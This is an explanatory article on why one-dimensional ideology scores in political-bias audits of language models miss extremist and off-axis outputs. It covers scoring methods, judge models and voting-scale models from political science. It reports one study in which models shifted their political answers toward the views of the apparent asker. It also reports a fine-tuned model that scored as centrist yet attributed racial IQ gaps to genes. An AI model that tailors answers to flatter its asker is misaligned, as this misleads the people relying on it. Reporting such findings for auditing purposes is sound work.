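# Why one-dimensional ideology scales miss extremist and off-axis outputs in language models

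## How language models are given a political score

Since about 2023, researchers have been testing whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, favour one side when they answer political questions. In a typical test, or audit, a researcher asks a model a set of political questions, gives each response points and averages the points. The result is often a *single-axis score*, one number that places the model between a left pole and a right pole. Some audits add a second number for social attitudes, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian.

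A model can score close to the centre and still write extremist text. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, describe one that did. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Businesses do this to fit a general model to their own subject or style. The examples were 200 economics questions with answers that favoured free markets, in the friendly tone of a chat assistant. The answers kept to economics and named no parties or politicians.

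The researchers called the result Econ-Right-Assistant and compared it with the *reference model*, GPT-4.1 before the fine-tuning. One of their measures was how much closer a model was to Democratic survey respondents than to Republican ones. The reference model scored +0.047, slightly nearer the Democrats, and Econ-Right-Assistant scored −0.002, almost exactly central. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the reference model scored −8.38 and Econ-Right-Assistant scored +1.38. From these scores alone, an auditor could reasonably call Econ-Right-Assistant the more balanced model. But when asked about Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his writing on race and intelligence, it attributed 70–80% of the IQ gap between Black and white people to genes, while the reference model gave a dismissive answer.

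Graham and colleagues also put 85 leading questions on hard-right themes, such as race science and antisemitism, to both models, and rated how extreme each response was from 0 to 1. This *extremity score* averaged 0.09 for the reference model and 0.29 for Econ-Right-Assistant. A score of 0.29 isn't high, because in the scoring guide it corresponds to rejecting a hateful premise with a brief explanation. Answers like the one about IQ were therefore presumably a minority, even on questions designed to provoke them. But it is three times the reference model's score, and nobody could have inferred it from a left-right score of −0.002.

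Extremist output defends positions at or beyond the edge of ordinary politics, though scholars disagree about where that edge lies and what makes a view extreme. Authoritarian output supports submission to authority, aggression that the authority approves, and enforced conformity. Idiosyncratic output brings together positions that no familiar party or ideology combines, such as open borders and a ban on trade unions. Any of these can be *off-axis*, meaning that it differs from the norm in some way other than being further left or right.

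### Questionnaires

The most widely used audit instrument is the Political Compass Test, a public web questionnaire from 2001. Its makers explain on their website, The Political Compass, that they found a single left-right axis inadequate for social attitudes. Their example is France's National Front, which commentators placed on the far right although its economic policies were sometimes to the left of the French Socialist Party's. The test therefore has two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each of 62 propositions, with no neutral option.

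The makers do not publish the scoring key. Auditors can submit a model's 62 answers to the website and copy down the coordinates, as Graham and colleagues did, or they can decide for themselves which way each proposition points. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, took the second route. They gave "strongly agree" +2 points, "agree" +1, "disagree" −1 and "strongly disagree" −2, then multiplied by +1 if agreement with the proposition was right-wing and by −1 if it was left-wing. With four invented propositions the sum goes like this:

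| Proposition | Answer | Points | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners pay too much tax | Strongly disagree | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| The state should own the railways | Agree | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Prison sentences are too short | Agree | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Factories need stricter pollution rules | Strongly agree | +2 | −1 | −2 |

The results add up to −4, and dividing by four gives a score of −1.0 on a scale from −2 to +2. That is a little less left-wing than the real scores of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lay between −1.10 and −1.18. (The one right-wing answer, on prisons, is no longer visible in the average.)

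The mix of propositions also affects the score. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing propositions, 20 left-wing ones and 6 with no political direction. A respondent who clicked "agree" on all 62 would get 36 − 20 = 16 points and score +0.26, right of centre, without having expressed any consistent view.

Other critics object to the instrument as a whole. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that its makers have documented little about how they developed or pretested it, that several propositions are loaded, and that one is about astrology. They ran it alongside statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and scored both with a different formula. For the right-wing statements they take the share of responses that agree minus the share that disagree, and call this the right bias. They do the same for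 the left-wing statements. The score is then

$$\frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 20% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 70%: its right bias is −0.5. If it agrees with 80% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, its left bias is +0.7, and the score is −0.6. A respondent who agrees with everything now gets exactly zero, because the two biases cancel. That removes the rightward drift, but it also means that a model which endorses both sides of every question gets the same score as a moderate.

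### Comparison with survey respondents

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 with OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of real people. The questions come from the American Trends Panel, a long-running US survey by the Pew Research Center, so the answers of Democrats and Republicans are already on record. Econ-Right-Assistant's −0.002 comes from OpinionQA.

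The auditor gives the model a survey question with lettered options and records the probability that the model assigns to each letter. The auditor then compares this spread of answers, say 70% A and 30% B, with the spread among Democrats or Republicans. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by the number of steps they would have to move. Dividing by the largest possible distance puts every question on a scale from 0 to 1.

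Take a question with three ordered options, and a model that always picks the first. If Democrats split 60/30/10, then 30% of their answers must move one step and 10% must move two, which makes 0.5, or 0.25 after division by the maximum of 2. If Republicans split 20/30/50, the distance is 1.3, or 0.65. Closeness is one minus distance, so the model is at 0.75 to the Democrats and 0.35 to the Republicans, and its partisan score on this question is +0.40. In general, for a group $G$ and $N$ questions, closeness is

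$$\text{Rep}_G = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \widetilde{W}(\text{model}_q, G_q)$$

where $\widetilde{W}$ is the scaled distance on question $q$, and the partisan score is the figure for Democrats minus the figure for Republicans.

Real scores are much smaller than +0.40. Over the 1,506 questions that Graham and colleagues used, the reference model's closeness was 0.709 to Democrats and 0.662 to Republicans, a difference of 0.047. One reason is that the two parties' supporters often answer alike. Of the 1,540 Pew questions in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, only 293 had a partisan gap above 0.2. A difference of a few hundredths can therefore be politically meaningful. A score of zero means only that a model is equally far from both parties, and it could be far from both.

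### Judge models

People rarely ask chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions. To score ordinary prose, researchers use a *judge model*, which is a language model that receives the question, the response and written criteria, and returns a number. Judge models make it practical to score thousands of responses, but the scores depend partly on the judge's own scoring tendencies and biases.

For their main measure, Graham and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each response from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 100 (strongly left-leaning), with 50 as neutral. They instructed it to look for implicit signals such as framing, omissions and tone toward tradition. They then repeated the scoring with three other judges. The judges' scores closely matched on which topics had shifted and in which direction, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but differed more on the size of the shifts. For a model with left-leaning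 economics training, the average leftward shift on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.15 when Claude Sonnet 5 scored the responses and 0.24 when GPT-4o did.

"Strongly right-leaning" is a vague endpoint, but an example text can make it more precise. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two anchors for each topic, one with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant. The judge reads both anchors and the new response, then scores the response on a five-point scale, from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) through 3 (balanced between them) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor). Phan and colleagues use this scale to train a model rather than to report audit results. A 3 earns the largest reward, and the reward falls off evenly on both sides.

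The scale's anchors are slanted answers to requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". If the anchors are lopsided, the midpoint is too. Any answer that matches the right-wing anchor gets the highest score, 5. An open call for violence would also get a 5, because the scale goes no higher.

### System prompts and steering

Like fine-tuning, a *system prompt* can change how a model scores. It is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the operator of a service places before the user's first message. It can assign the model a role, a tone or rules. Anthropic adds a system prompt on political even-handedness to conversations on its Claude website but not to requests that developers send directly to the model. When Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 both ways, adding the prompt raised their measure of even treatment in tone and framing from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered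 their measure of helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. An audit of the model without the prompt may therefore not describe what visitors to the website get.

*Steering* changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to push its output toward some trait. Researchers can look for a direction in the activations that goes with the trait, for example by subtracting the average activations on neutral text from those on partisan text. They then add a multiple of that direction while the model writes. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends when researchers stop adding the direction.

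### The usual finding

Nearly all recent audits find the average model economically left and socially libertarian. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the Political Compass propositions and scored them with a version of the agree-minus-disagree formula. All eight were left-libertarian, with economic scores from −0.567 to −0.917 and social scores from −0.254 to −0.814.

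A long-standing worry is that such results come from forced choices. In 2024 Röttger and colleagues showed that models can give different answers to the Political Compass when they must pick an option than when they write freely. Several later audits have therefore used free text. Faulborn and colleagues classified 88,110 responses, most of them free text, and concluded that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, though instruction-trained models still mostly leaned left. *POW* (2025) replaces the four options with short essays from 27 models. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) scores eight models by the arguments they include, put first and develop at length in open-ended answers, and places all eight in the libertarian-left quadrant. The left lean therefore persists in free text, though it is sometimes smaller.

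It is less clear how much this reveals about a model's settled preferences. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports the same tendency in larger models but cautions against reading it as a stable ideology in every one. The study shuffles the answer options, so a model that picks by position rather than content tends to score near the centre of the compass. A central score in this study can therefore mean that the model barely responded to the politics of the questions.

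The scores also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the 500 Pew questions that divide the parties most. With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to 14–43%. The matching sentence from a progressive Democrat changed it much less, to 85–93%. In a follow-up on 30 of the questions, the researchers asked the models to guess which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, and they chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

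## What is lost when many answers become one number

However an audit collects its answers, the auditor ends by combining them into one score. Combining them on a single axis can lose information in five ways. Adding a second axis, the usual remedy, helps with only some of these.

### Projection

Most single-axis scores are weighted sums. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are a model's positions on $n$ questions or themes, and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the weights, the score is

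$$s = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

In a simple questionnaire, the weights differ only in sign. *Navigating the digital spectrum* sets up a linear problem to recover the Political Compass's unpublished weights, with the chosen options as inputs and the website's two coordinates as targets. Other researchers derive the weights from the answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses principal component analysis to map answers to questions from a large US election survey onto one dimension. This method picks the weights that make the respondents' scores vary as much as possible.

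Suppose a score gives a weight of 0.9 to economics and 0.1 to authority, each on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers mean right-wing or authoritarian. After some further training, a model moves by −0.2 on economics and +1.8 on authority. The score changes by

$$0.9 \times (-0.2) + 0.1 \times 1.8 = -0.18 + 0.18 = 0$$

The model has moved almost half the length of the authority scale, but its score has not changed because the shift is perpendicular to $w$. With two themes, there is one such direction. With $n$ questions there are $n-1$ independent ones, so a single score from 62 propositions misses changes in 61 independent directions. A real shift will rarely be exactly perpendicular to $w$, but a large shift can still have little effect on the score. If the model had moved by +1.8 on authority and not at all on economics, the score would have risen by 0.18, which an auditor would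 probably read as a slight drift to the right.

Weights that come from survey respondents can also misplace models with unusual combinations of views. Among voters, support for open borders tends to go with the left and support for banning trade unions with the right, so the two positions get weights of opposite sign. A model that supports both scores near the middle, like people with no strong view on either.

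### Averaging

An average is a weighted sum with equal weights, but it has a problem of its own that is easy to fix. Take two models that each answer ten questions on a scale from −2 to +2. One answers 0 every time. The other answers −2 five times and +2 five times; it might want to nationalise the banks and deport every immigrant. Both have a mean of 0. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, tells them apart:

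$$\frac{10 \times 0^2}{10} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5 \times (-2)^2 + 5 \times 2^2}{10} = 4$$

The standard deviation, here 0 and 2 for the two models, is one way to measure the spread of a model's answers. An auditor can calculate it from answers they already have. Only issue-by-issue scores can show how often real models score near the center because opposing answers cancel out.

Averaging over different wordings of the prompt can hide just as much. *Navigating the digital spectrum* splits the variance of a compass coordinate $C$ into two parts, where $s$ is the wording:

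$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty under a fixed wording, which the study calculates from the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer options. The second term is the effect of changing the wording. If a model averages −1 under one wording and +1 under another, with a variance of 0.5 under each, the total variance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the mean is again 0. This model isn't a centrist under either wording. Its spread across issues could still be small, since it might lean the same way on every issue under a given wording.

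### Rare outputs

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's responses score $e$ and that the rest average $m$. The overall mean is $(1-p)m + pe$, so the rare responses move it by

$$p(e - m)$$

Suppose a model's ordinary responses average −0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1, and 1% of its responses score +1, the most right-wing score possible. Those extreme responses move the mean by 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012, from −0.200 to −0.188. Scores from different judge models can differ by far more than that, so no auditor would remark on the shift. Yet a service that answers a million political questions a day would give 10,000 extreme responses daily. The share of extreme responses would have to reach 8.3% to move the mean by 0.1.

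Extremes on opposite sides also offset each other. If a further 1% of responses score −1, the shift shrinks from 0.012 to 0.004, although the model now produces twice as many extreme responses. And if the extreme responses are off-axis, $e$ may equal $m$. The model could then recommend abolishing elections, in terms neither left nor right, in any share of its responses without moving the mean.

The tail rate is the share of responses beyond a set threshold of extremity. In these examples, it would rise from 0 to 1% and then to 2%. Calculating it requires a measure of extremity that applies equally to every side, and enough responses to catch the rare extreme ones.

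### Folded items

Some questions get the same answer from both ends of the spectrum for opposite reasons. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, give the example of the statement that current enforcement of US immigration law is fine. People who agree are probably moderates. A conservative may disagree because he thinks enforcement is too weak, and a liberal because she thinks it is too harsh. An auditor with a fixed scoring key has to count disagreement as either left-wing or right-wing, and so will misclassify either the conservative or the liberal.

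More sophisticated methods estimate from the answers themselves what each question reveals. The standard tool is item response theory, which estimates the positions of the respondents and the properties of the questions together. In its *two-parameter logistic model*, the probability that a respondent agrees with a statement is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the respondent's position and $b$ is the position at which agreement is as likely as disagreement. The discrimination $a$ measures how steeply the probability of agreement rises around that point. When $a$ is near zero, the answer gives almost no information about the respondent's position.

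Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied this approach to language models. They gave 105 statements to six models, some of which they had fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative. They used the two-parameter model to analyze whether a language model declined to take a side, and a related model with several ordered answers to analyze how far it agreed. Questions that separate the language models well count for more in such a score, which is an improvement on equal weights. But in both formulas, the probability of agreeing with a right-wing statement only rises as a respondent moves further right.

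An *unfolding model* assumes instead that people agree with statements close to their own position and reject those far from it on either side. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use one from psychology, the generalized graded unfolding model. It starts with four hypothetical responses: disagree from below, agree from below, agree from above and disagree from above, where "below" means from the left. It gives each a probability and then adds up the two kinds of agreement, because an observer can't tell them apart. For a yes-or-no item at position $\delta$, with $d = \theta - \delta$, their general formula reduces to

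$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{e^{a(d-\tau)} + e^{a(2d-\tau)}}{1 + e^{a(d-\tau)} + e^{a(2d-\tau)} + e^{3ad}}$$

The four terms in the denominator stand for the four hypothetical responses, in the order just given, and $\tau$ controls how wide the zone of agreement is. With $a = 2$, both items at position 0 and $\tau = -1$, the two models predict the following rates of agreement:

| Respondent's position | Two-parameter logistic | Unfolding |
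|---|---|---|
| −2 (far left) | 2% | 12% |
| −1 | 12% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| +1 | 88% | 53% |
| +2 (far right) | 98% | 12% |

When a researcher fits the logistic model to a folded item, the kind of error depends on how many people are at each end. If both ends are well populated, the best-fitting curve is almost flat and the item contributes almost nothing to the score. This happened when Duck-Mayr and Montgomery surveyed 2,621 people using ten statements about immigration. Under a standard model, the moderate statements provided almost no information. The scores were only slightly worse, because the other statements compensated. The unfolding scores correlated with people's self-described ideology at 0.627 and the standard scores at 0.618.

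If one end is much smaller than the other, the curve stays steep and the small group ends up on the wrong side. A legislature might hold 100 votes, all with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, where "agree" now means voting with the right. A member's best-fitting position is the one at which the predicted share of votes with the right equals the actual share. A loyal left-winger who votes with the right once gets $\ln(1/99)/2 = -2.3$. A radical who does so five times, because the left's own bills don't go far enough, gets $\ln(5/95)/2 = -1.5$ and so appears more moderate than the loyal left-winger.

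Political scientists usually place members of Congress with NOMINATE, a method developed by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. It turns hundreds of yes-or-no votes, or roll calls, into a map of the members (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, 2009, *X-Politics*). Each vote gets a line that divides the map into a "yes" side and a "no" side, and the further a member is from the line, the more predictable that member's vote. In 2019, the new Democrats in the US House of Representatives included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, nicknamed "the Squad". They had a reputation as the far left of the House, but NOMINATE placed them among the moderates of their party.

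*Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis, 2026) traces the four representatives' moderate scores to a handful of votes. On an emergency spending bill for the border, they were the only Democrats to vote no, alongside all but three Republicans. NOMINATE gave their votes an average probability of 19% even after it had moved them toward the Republicans. The move barely worsened the fit on other votes, because any position on the Democratic side of the line dividing the parties fits the many party-line votes well. Among the 58 first-term Democrats with scores, Pressley ranked as the 17th most liberal and Tlaib as the 34th.

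Their stated reasons were not conservative. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery describe a similar vote on a bill to prevent a government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it had no money for a border wall, while left-wing Democrats opposed it because it didn't cut the budget for detention facilities enough. When they ran their unfolding model on 846 votes from that House, the Squad came out as its most liberal members. Nearly 17% of the votes were folded, meaning that the two ends voted together against the middle. On simulated data with no folded votes, the model's scores were almost the same as the standard ones, with a correlation of 0.999.

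Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, offer a different explanation. Ocasio-Cortez and Barbara Lee, another Democrat, both have very liberal voting records, but only Ocasio-Cortez often votes against her own party's bills. An unfolding model can't represent this, since two members at the same position must have the same chance of rejecting a bill. Fowler and Lewis therefore keep the logistic curve and give each member of the majority party a personal probability $\rho$ of voting no in protest. It applies only when at least 90% of the party votes yes:

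$$P(\text{yes}) = (1 - \rho)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

In the next Congress, when the Squad had six members, the standard model ranked them between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. With the correction, they were six of the seven most liberal members. Fewer than one vote in 500 is a protest vote by this measure, so very few unusual votes were enough to misplace the members who cast them. The correction hardly matters for most members, and Fowler and Lewis call the consequences for most research modest. It matters more to an auditor who is looking for extremists, because they are the ones it affects.

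The Hill's opinion piece *Is AOC the most conservative Democrat in Congress?* takes Ocasio-Cortez's score as evidence that political scientists misunderstand ideology and that the liberal-conservative scale is at fault. The corrected scores count against this argument because they are also positions on a single line. Researchers could place the Squad on that line reasonably well once they had a better account of how positions translate into votes.

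Roll-call records don't show why legislators voted as they did. A language model can give reasons, so if the auditor collects free-text answers, a judge model can identify whether a response rejects a compromise from the left or from the right. A multiple-choice audit loses that information before scoring.

### Coverage

A topic missing from the questionnaire has zero weight in the score. If the questions cover only taxes and schools, a model's view on political violence can move from one end of the scale to the other without changing the score. Adding one question about violence helps only a little, because in an average of 101 answers, a 2-point shift on one answer moves the score by about 0.02.

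Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their 105 statements cover economic and social conservatism in the United States and leave out foreign policy, environmentalism, nationalism and technocracy. Refusals narrow the coverage further. The unmodified GPT-3.5 in their study, now a very old model, declined to take a side 92.55% of the time, so its left-right score came from about eight statements per run.

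Researchers usually separate left from right with questions that divide people, which makes extremism even harder to detect. Törnberg and Schimmel chose their survey questions this way, and Poole and Rosenthal drop every roll call on which the minority was below 2.5%. This is sensible for measuring partisanship, because a question that Democrats and Republicans answer alike doesn't help identify a respondent's side. But it can exclude the questions on which an extremist model would stand out, because those are questions on which one would hope for near-consensus, such as whether the losers of an election should accept defeat or whether an ethnic minority should keep the vote.

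### The case for one dimension

Despite these losses, political scientists have long relied on a single axis because it predicts a great deal. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analysed more than ten million individual choices in congressional roll calls from 1789 to 1985. One dimension accounted for about 80% of them, and a second added only about 3 percentage points. Always guessing that a House member voted with the majority would be right 66.7% of the time, so one dimension removes roughly 40% of that guess's errors.

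The economist Kenneth Koford objected that a single line would do fairly well even if voting were really two-dimensional, because it gives some help with every vote that isn't at right angles to it. Poole and Rosenthal worked out how much help. If members and votes were spread evenly over two dimensions and everyone voted strictly by position, one line would classify 78.9% of choices correctly, which is uncomfortably close to the 80% they observed. But real members don't vote strictly by position, and even two dimensions classify only 83.5% correctly. With that rate of error, a single line through an evenly two-dimensional Congress would get

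$$0.835 \times 0.789 + 0.165 \times 0.211 = 0.694$$

or 69.4%. Congress is much closer to a line than that. The fit has since improved, to about 93% of choices in the Congress of 2007–2008, according to McCarty and colleagues.

A politician's view on one issue, such as the minimum wage, is also a fair guide to their views on many unrelated issues. Poole and Rosenthal scaled one House four times, each time using a different group of issues. The distances between members correlated at around 0.9 across the domestic groups, and at 0.7 to 0.8 between those groups and foreign policy.

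A single number also lets an auditor compare fifty models, or ten versions of one model, and anyone can check the sums. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the fixed options of the Political Compass miss much of what free answers would contain, but defends them as a consistent basis for comparison in an experiment with millions of responses, where longer answers would have taken too much computation.

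It is uncertain how far the evidence from Congress applies to language models. Party discipline and elections push members of Congress to vote with their parties. Ordinary citizens are under less of this pressure, and Faulborn and colleagues cite research finding that two dimensions describe the US public's ideology better than one. Models learn from text by both groups, and then from whatever their developers add.

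The percentages are also averages, so they can be high even when a model is seriously wrong about a few unusual members. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2021) report in their *Online Appendix* that a standard one-dimensional model classified 96% of votes correctly in the same House where it placed the Squad among the moderates.

### What a second axis repairs

A second axis captures one more direction of change. With separate scores for economics and authority, the shift of (−0.2, +1.8) would appear as a small move to the left and a large move toward authority. Describing votes in Congress required a second axis between about 1937 and 1970. Many Southern Democrats then supported their party's economic policies but opposed civil rights for Black Americans, while some conservative Republicans did the reverse, and McCarty and colleagues find that one score could not describe both groups. But two scores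 from 62 answers still leave 60 independent directions in which a model's answers can change without changing either score.

Coverage improves only as far as the new axis brings new questions. A set of items on authority adds nothing about foreign policy.

A second axis separates opposing views that fall on different axes, such as left-wing economics and right-wing social views. But each axis score is still a mean, so opposing answers on the same axis still cancel, and rare responses still have little effect. Five answers of −2 and five of +2 on questions about authority average to zero on the authority axis. If a share $p$ of responses are rare ones with mean score $e$, and the rest have mean score $m$, the rare responses move the axis score by $p(e-m)$, which is about a hundredth of a point when $p$ is 1%.

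The evidence mostly suggests that adding a second dimension doesn't solve the problem of folded items, although rebels who vote with their opponents might be expressing some other disagreement. Fowler and Lewis added more and more dimensions to the standard model, and its first dimension never came close to their corrected scores. In Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's tests, the two-dimensional versions of the standard model and of the most widely used form of NOMINATE both left the Squad among the moderates. A variant of NOMINATE fitted to that Congress alone did place the four on the far left, but it did so by treating some votes as purely second-dimension issues. The Squad and the Republicans would have had to agree on those issues, yet their stated reasons were often opposed. The same variant, applied to the previous House, placed several of the most uncompromising conservatives among the moderates.

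## Moderate on average or moderate on each issue

A person or a model can score near the centre of a political scale in three ways. They may hold centrist views on most issues. They may have no views, and answer at random or not at all. Or they may hold strong views that offset each other, such as wanting both a wealth tax and a ban on immigration. People with offsetting views often have an *idiosyncratic profile* that no familiar party shares.

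Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about which of these is most common among voters. Much of the argument is about measurement, and the same problems affect audits of language models.

### The argument about moderate voters

Philip Converse argued in 1964 that only a sophisticated few organise their opinions into a broad ideology. For most Americans, a view on one issue poorly predicted views on others. In 2016 David Broockman argued that many voters who look moderate on average hold extreme views on individual issues, and that voters rarely support explicitly centrist policies.

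Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Moderates*, pointing out that true centrists also give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. A centrist might oppose raising the US federal minimum wage to $20 an hour (a conservative answer) and also oppose lowering it to $5 (a liberal one). A voter who wants a $20 minimum wage and a total ban on abortion also gives one answer of each kind, so two yes-or-no questions are not enough to tell these voters apart.

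Fowler and colleagues think they can distinguish people who are moderate on each issue from people who are moderate only on average if they have answers to at least 20 questions, because a centrist's answers depend predictably on how far each proposal goes. They fitted a *mixture model* to surveys of more than 280,000 people from 2012 to 2018. The model sorts respondents into groups according to which of three formulas best predicts their answers. Each formula gives the probability that respondent $i$ answers yes to question $j$.

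For people whose views fit the left-right line, the probability of a given answer follows a two-parameter logistic curve that depends on the respondent's position. For people with genuine views that don't fit the line, the probability is $\lambda_j$, and for people who aren't paying attention, it is 0.5. About three-quarters of voters were in the first group. Fowler and colleagues concluded that most people who give mixed answers are centrists, a smaller number have idiosyncratic views, and fewer still are guessing.

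In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) trace this result to the formula $\lambda_j$. It has no respondent index $i$, so the model gives everyone in the idiosyncratic group the same chance of saying yes to a given question, as if they all shared one unusual set of beliefs. People in the left-right group can be anywhere along the line. In effect, the model sorts respondents by whether they are closer to a line or to a single point. More people will be close to the line simply because it spans more positions.

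Suppose that economic and social views each run from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and that the line goes from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1). Some voters are at (−1, +1), left-wing on the economy and right-wing on social questions, and others are at (+1, −1). If the model places its point at (−1, +1), it classifies the voters there correctly. The voters at (+1, −1) are 2.8 units from that point but only 1.4 from the middle of the line, so, leaving aside the inattentive group, the model counts them as moderates even though they have strong views on both subjects.

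Broockman and Lauderdale got this result when they simulated 2,500 voters answering 100 questions. In the real surveys, too, the supposedly idiosyncratic voters formed a narrow cluster off the line, and the model usually placed voters with the opposite combination of views on the line. The cluster leaned conservative in some years and liberal in others, so it probably wasn't one stable group of people.

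The reply casts doubt on the finding about centrists but doesn't establish the opposite. To settle the question, researchers would probably have to offer survey respondents centrist policies and see whether they choose them.

### Language models among voters, legislators and justices

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi asked the same question about 43 models. They told each model to answer survey questions as if it were a voter, vote on bills as if it were a member of Congress, or vote on cases as if it were a Supreme Court justice. They then used real people's answers and votes to place the models among those people.

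| Comparison group | Questions | Where the models land |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | Mostly between the parties, but liberal on a second dimension linked to civil rights |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | Left of the moderate conservatives, but mostly fairly central |
| 60,000 voters | 46 survey questions from 2022 | All on the Democratic side, some beyond the average strong Democrat |

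The same models therefore look moderate in one comparison and strongly liberal in another. In the comparison with voters, the researchers scored voters and models on the first principal component, which explains only 32% of the variation in the answers to the 46 questions.

The researchers also scored the models on each issue separately. On this scale, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. Three of the models show how different the results can be (the averages and standard deviations are calculated here from the published issue scores):

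| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Phi 3.5 MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.65 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
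| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| **Average** | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| **Standard deviation** | – | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Phi 3.5 MoE, a Microsoft model, has almost the same average as the median voter, but it is well to the right of the average strong Republican on police and well to the left of the average strong Democrat on climate. GPT-4o is liberal on nearly everything, so its average is a good summary of its positions.

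Phi is unusual, though. Across all the models and issues, about half of the positions are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% are more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The paper's abstract attributes the models' apparent moderation to offsetting partisan positions, but on the survey questions, most models have few strongly conservative positions to offset the liberal ones.

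A model can score beyond the average strong Democrat on an issue without endorsing anything radical. Each issue score depends on only four to eight questions, and the average for strong Democrats includes people who disagree with their party on some of them, so a model that gives the usual Democratic answer every time can score beyond that average. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models with published issue scores have the same score, −0.21, presumably because they all gave the same answers.

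### Variance of yes-or-no answers

To compare the models' consistency with voters', the researchers coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of the 46 answers. The variance averaged 0.60 for models and 0.61 for strong partisans, and was 0.79 for the median voter. On survey questions, models are therefore more consistent than most voters.

But this variance is a poor measure of spread. If $p$ is the share of conservative answers, the mean is $2p-1$. Every answer squared is 1, so

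$$\text{variance} = 1 - (2p-1)^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

The variance depends only on $p$, the share of conservative answers, so it adds no information once $p$ is known. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 18% conservative answers and 0.79 to about 27% (or to 82% and 73%, for a conservative respondent). The variance also can't separate centrists from people with offsetting views. A centrist who rejects both a $20 and a $5 minimum wage has the maximum variance of 1, as does a voter who wants a $20 minimum wage and a ban on abortion.

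The researchers report a second measure, based on how precisely item response theory can locate each respondent. It has a similar problem, because the precision depends on whether the respondent is in the middle or near an end of the scale.

The formula also affects how to read the study's comparison of models before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 70B gave 26% conservative answers, with a variance of 0.77. Afterwards it gave 17%, with a variance of 0.57. The researchers suggest that the training both shifts models to the left and makes their views more coherent. On this measure, the increase in coherence follows almost automatically from the shift to the left.

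The models' votes scatter much more on bills and court cases. Here the researchers recorded whether each vote matched the usual Republican or Democratic vote. The median variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for cases, which by the formula correspond to splits of about 79–21 and 55–45. Legislators and justices, whom the researchers compared with their own side, had median variances of 0.19 and 0.30, so they voted against their side about 5% and 8% of the time.

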